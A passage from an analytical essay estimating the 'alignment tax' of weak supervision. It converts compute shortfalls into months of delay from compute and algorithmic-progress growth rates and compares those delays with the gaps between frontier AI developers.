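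Better methods for weak supervision might also have a negative tax. Burns and colleagues point out that it would be convenient today to align GPT-4 with only weak human supervision, or with supervision from a GPT-3-level model. Developers would want to get more ability out of their models with cheap labels whether or not they cared about safety. This helps with adoption, but if careful and careless developers both use the method, both of their shortfalls shrink and the difference between them may not change.

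InstructGPT's gain also came from tasks on which people could tell a good answer from a bad one, so the labels were good. It gives little reason to expect a similar gain from alignment on tasks where the labels are weak.

### Months of lead

A 10x tax is easier to judge when expressed as a delay. Converting it requires the growth rate of effective compute, which is the growth in training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms and data.

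Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training compute for leading language models at 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Epoch AI lists a published estimate from 2024 of 3x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a main estimate of 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x across model families.

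If compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year, or 1.18 OOMs. A shortfall of one OOM then takes 12/1.18 = 10.2 months to make up. If algorithms improve 6x a year, it takes 8.1 months. The table gives the times for other rates of algorithmic improvement and for larger shortfalls, with compute growth fixed at 5x a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Delay for a 10x shortfall | Delay for 25x | Delay for 300x |
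|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 3x | 10 months | 14 months | 25 months |
| 6x | 8 months | 11 months | 20 months |
| 10x | 7 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 50x | 5 months | 7 months | 12 months |

The 10x row is the best guess of Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's survey of these estimates. It includes progress in post-training. The 2x and 50x rows are the ends of his 80% interval. Some other estimates are higher than his and some are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that come to roughly 3x or 4x a year, including a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

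At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16x to 60x a year, which would cut the delay for one order of magnitude of compute to between five and six months. The estimate measures how fast the minimum compute needed for a given capability level falls after a model first reaches that level. This rate may be more relevant because a developer held back by weak labels would also be catching up to a level others had already reached.

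Even the shorter delays are long compared with the gap between the leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point gap equals about 1.7 months of progress.

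Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a similarly close race in March 2026, using ratings based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 Elo points of each other, and a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is somewhat wider. Epoch AI estimated that it has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so converting points to months this way can be off by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI later estimated a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

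A leading developer that lost one order of magnitude of effective compute on everything, while its rivals lost nothing, would fall back eight to ten months, which would put it behind the best open-weight models. A lead of 1.7 months would cover a shortfall of only about 1.5x, and a lead of four months would cover about 2.5x to 3x.

The delay could be longer than the table shows if compute grows more slowly. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute didn't grow at all, a developer would have to rely on better algorithms alone, and making up one OOM would take 25 months if algorithms improved 3x a year, or 15 months at 6x.

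If a developer stopped scaling, its algorithms might also improve more slowly, because it would miss the gains from improvements that help only larger models. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small compute scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100x, and they attribute much of the difference to such improvements.

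If weak labels also halve the benefit of each OOM, every figure in the table doubles.

### GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4

The figure behind the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is the median compute shortfall for language tasks. Weak supervision didn't turn one product into the other in the experiment, as the comparison suggests. The shortfall ranged from about 1x on many language tasks to several thousand on reward modelling, so a developer can't apply the median to a new task without knowing which of these it resembles.

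The loss also affects only what the developer trained with weak labels. In the standard method, the weakly supervised student would be the reward model, and the assistant would be a separate model that starts with all the abilities of the pretrained GPT-4. An assistant for lawyers could therefore draft a contract with GPT-4's command of language and knowledge of the law, even if the reward model used to train it judged what serves the client only as well as a much smaller model would. A customer who compared the assistant with GPT-3.5 would find it far better at drafting, and might not notice its poorer judgement until a clause caused trouble.

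Averaging over everything the assistant does would not solve the problem. If a tenth of its tasks have a shortfall of 25x and the rest have none, the average is 0.14 OOMs, or about 1.4x. That might be tolerable for a product that mostly writes emails. But if the affected tenth consists of decisions about whether code is safe to run, all the other code the assistant writes depends on those decisions.

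Training a larger model could make up a shortfall described as "GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4" on some tasks but not on others, and Young's theory shows why. In a narrow model, unrelated concepts have to share directions, so safety and a capability can interfere by accident. The expected tax rate from this interference is about m/d, where m is the number of unrelated capabilities and d is the width of the model's internal representation. With 100 capabilities, the rate falls from 0.1 at a width of 1,000 to 0.01 at a width of 10,000. It doesn't fall if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the width. A tax that comes from a real conflict between safety and the task stays the same at any width.

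Young suggests plotting the tax on each task against model size to see which kind of tax it is. The same plot would be useful for the compute shortfall, although the cause is different. OpenAI's results show both patterns. A larger student would recover at least some of the loss on the language tasks, but almost none on chess with the smallest supervisors.
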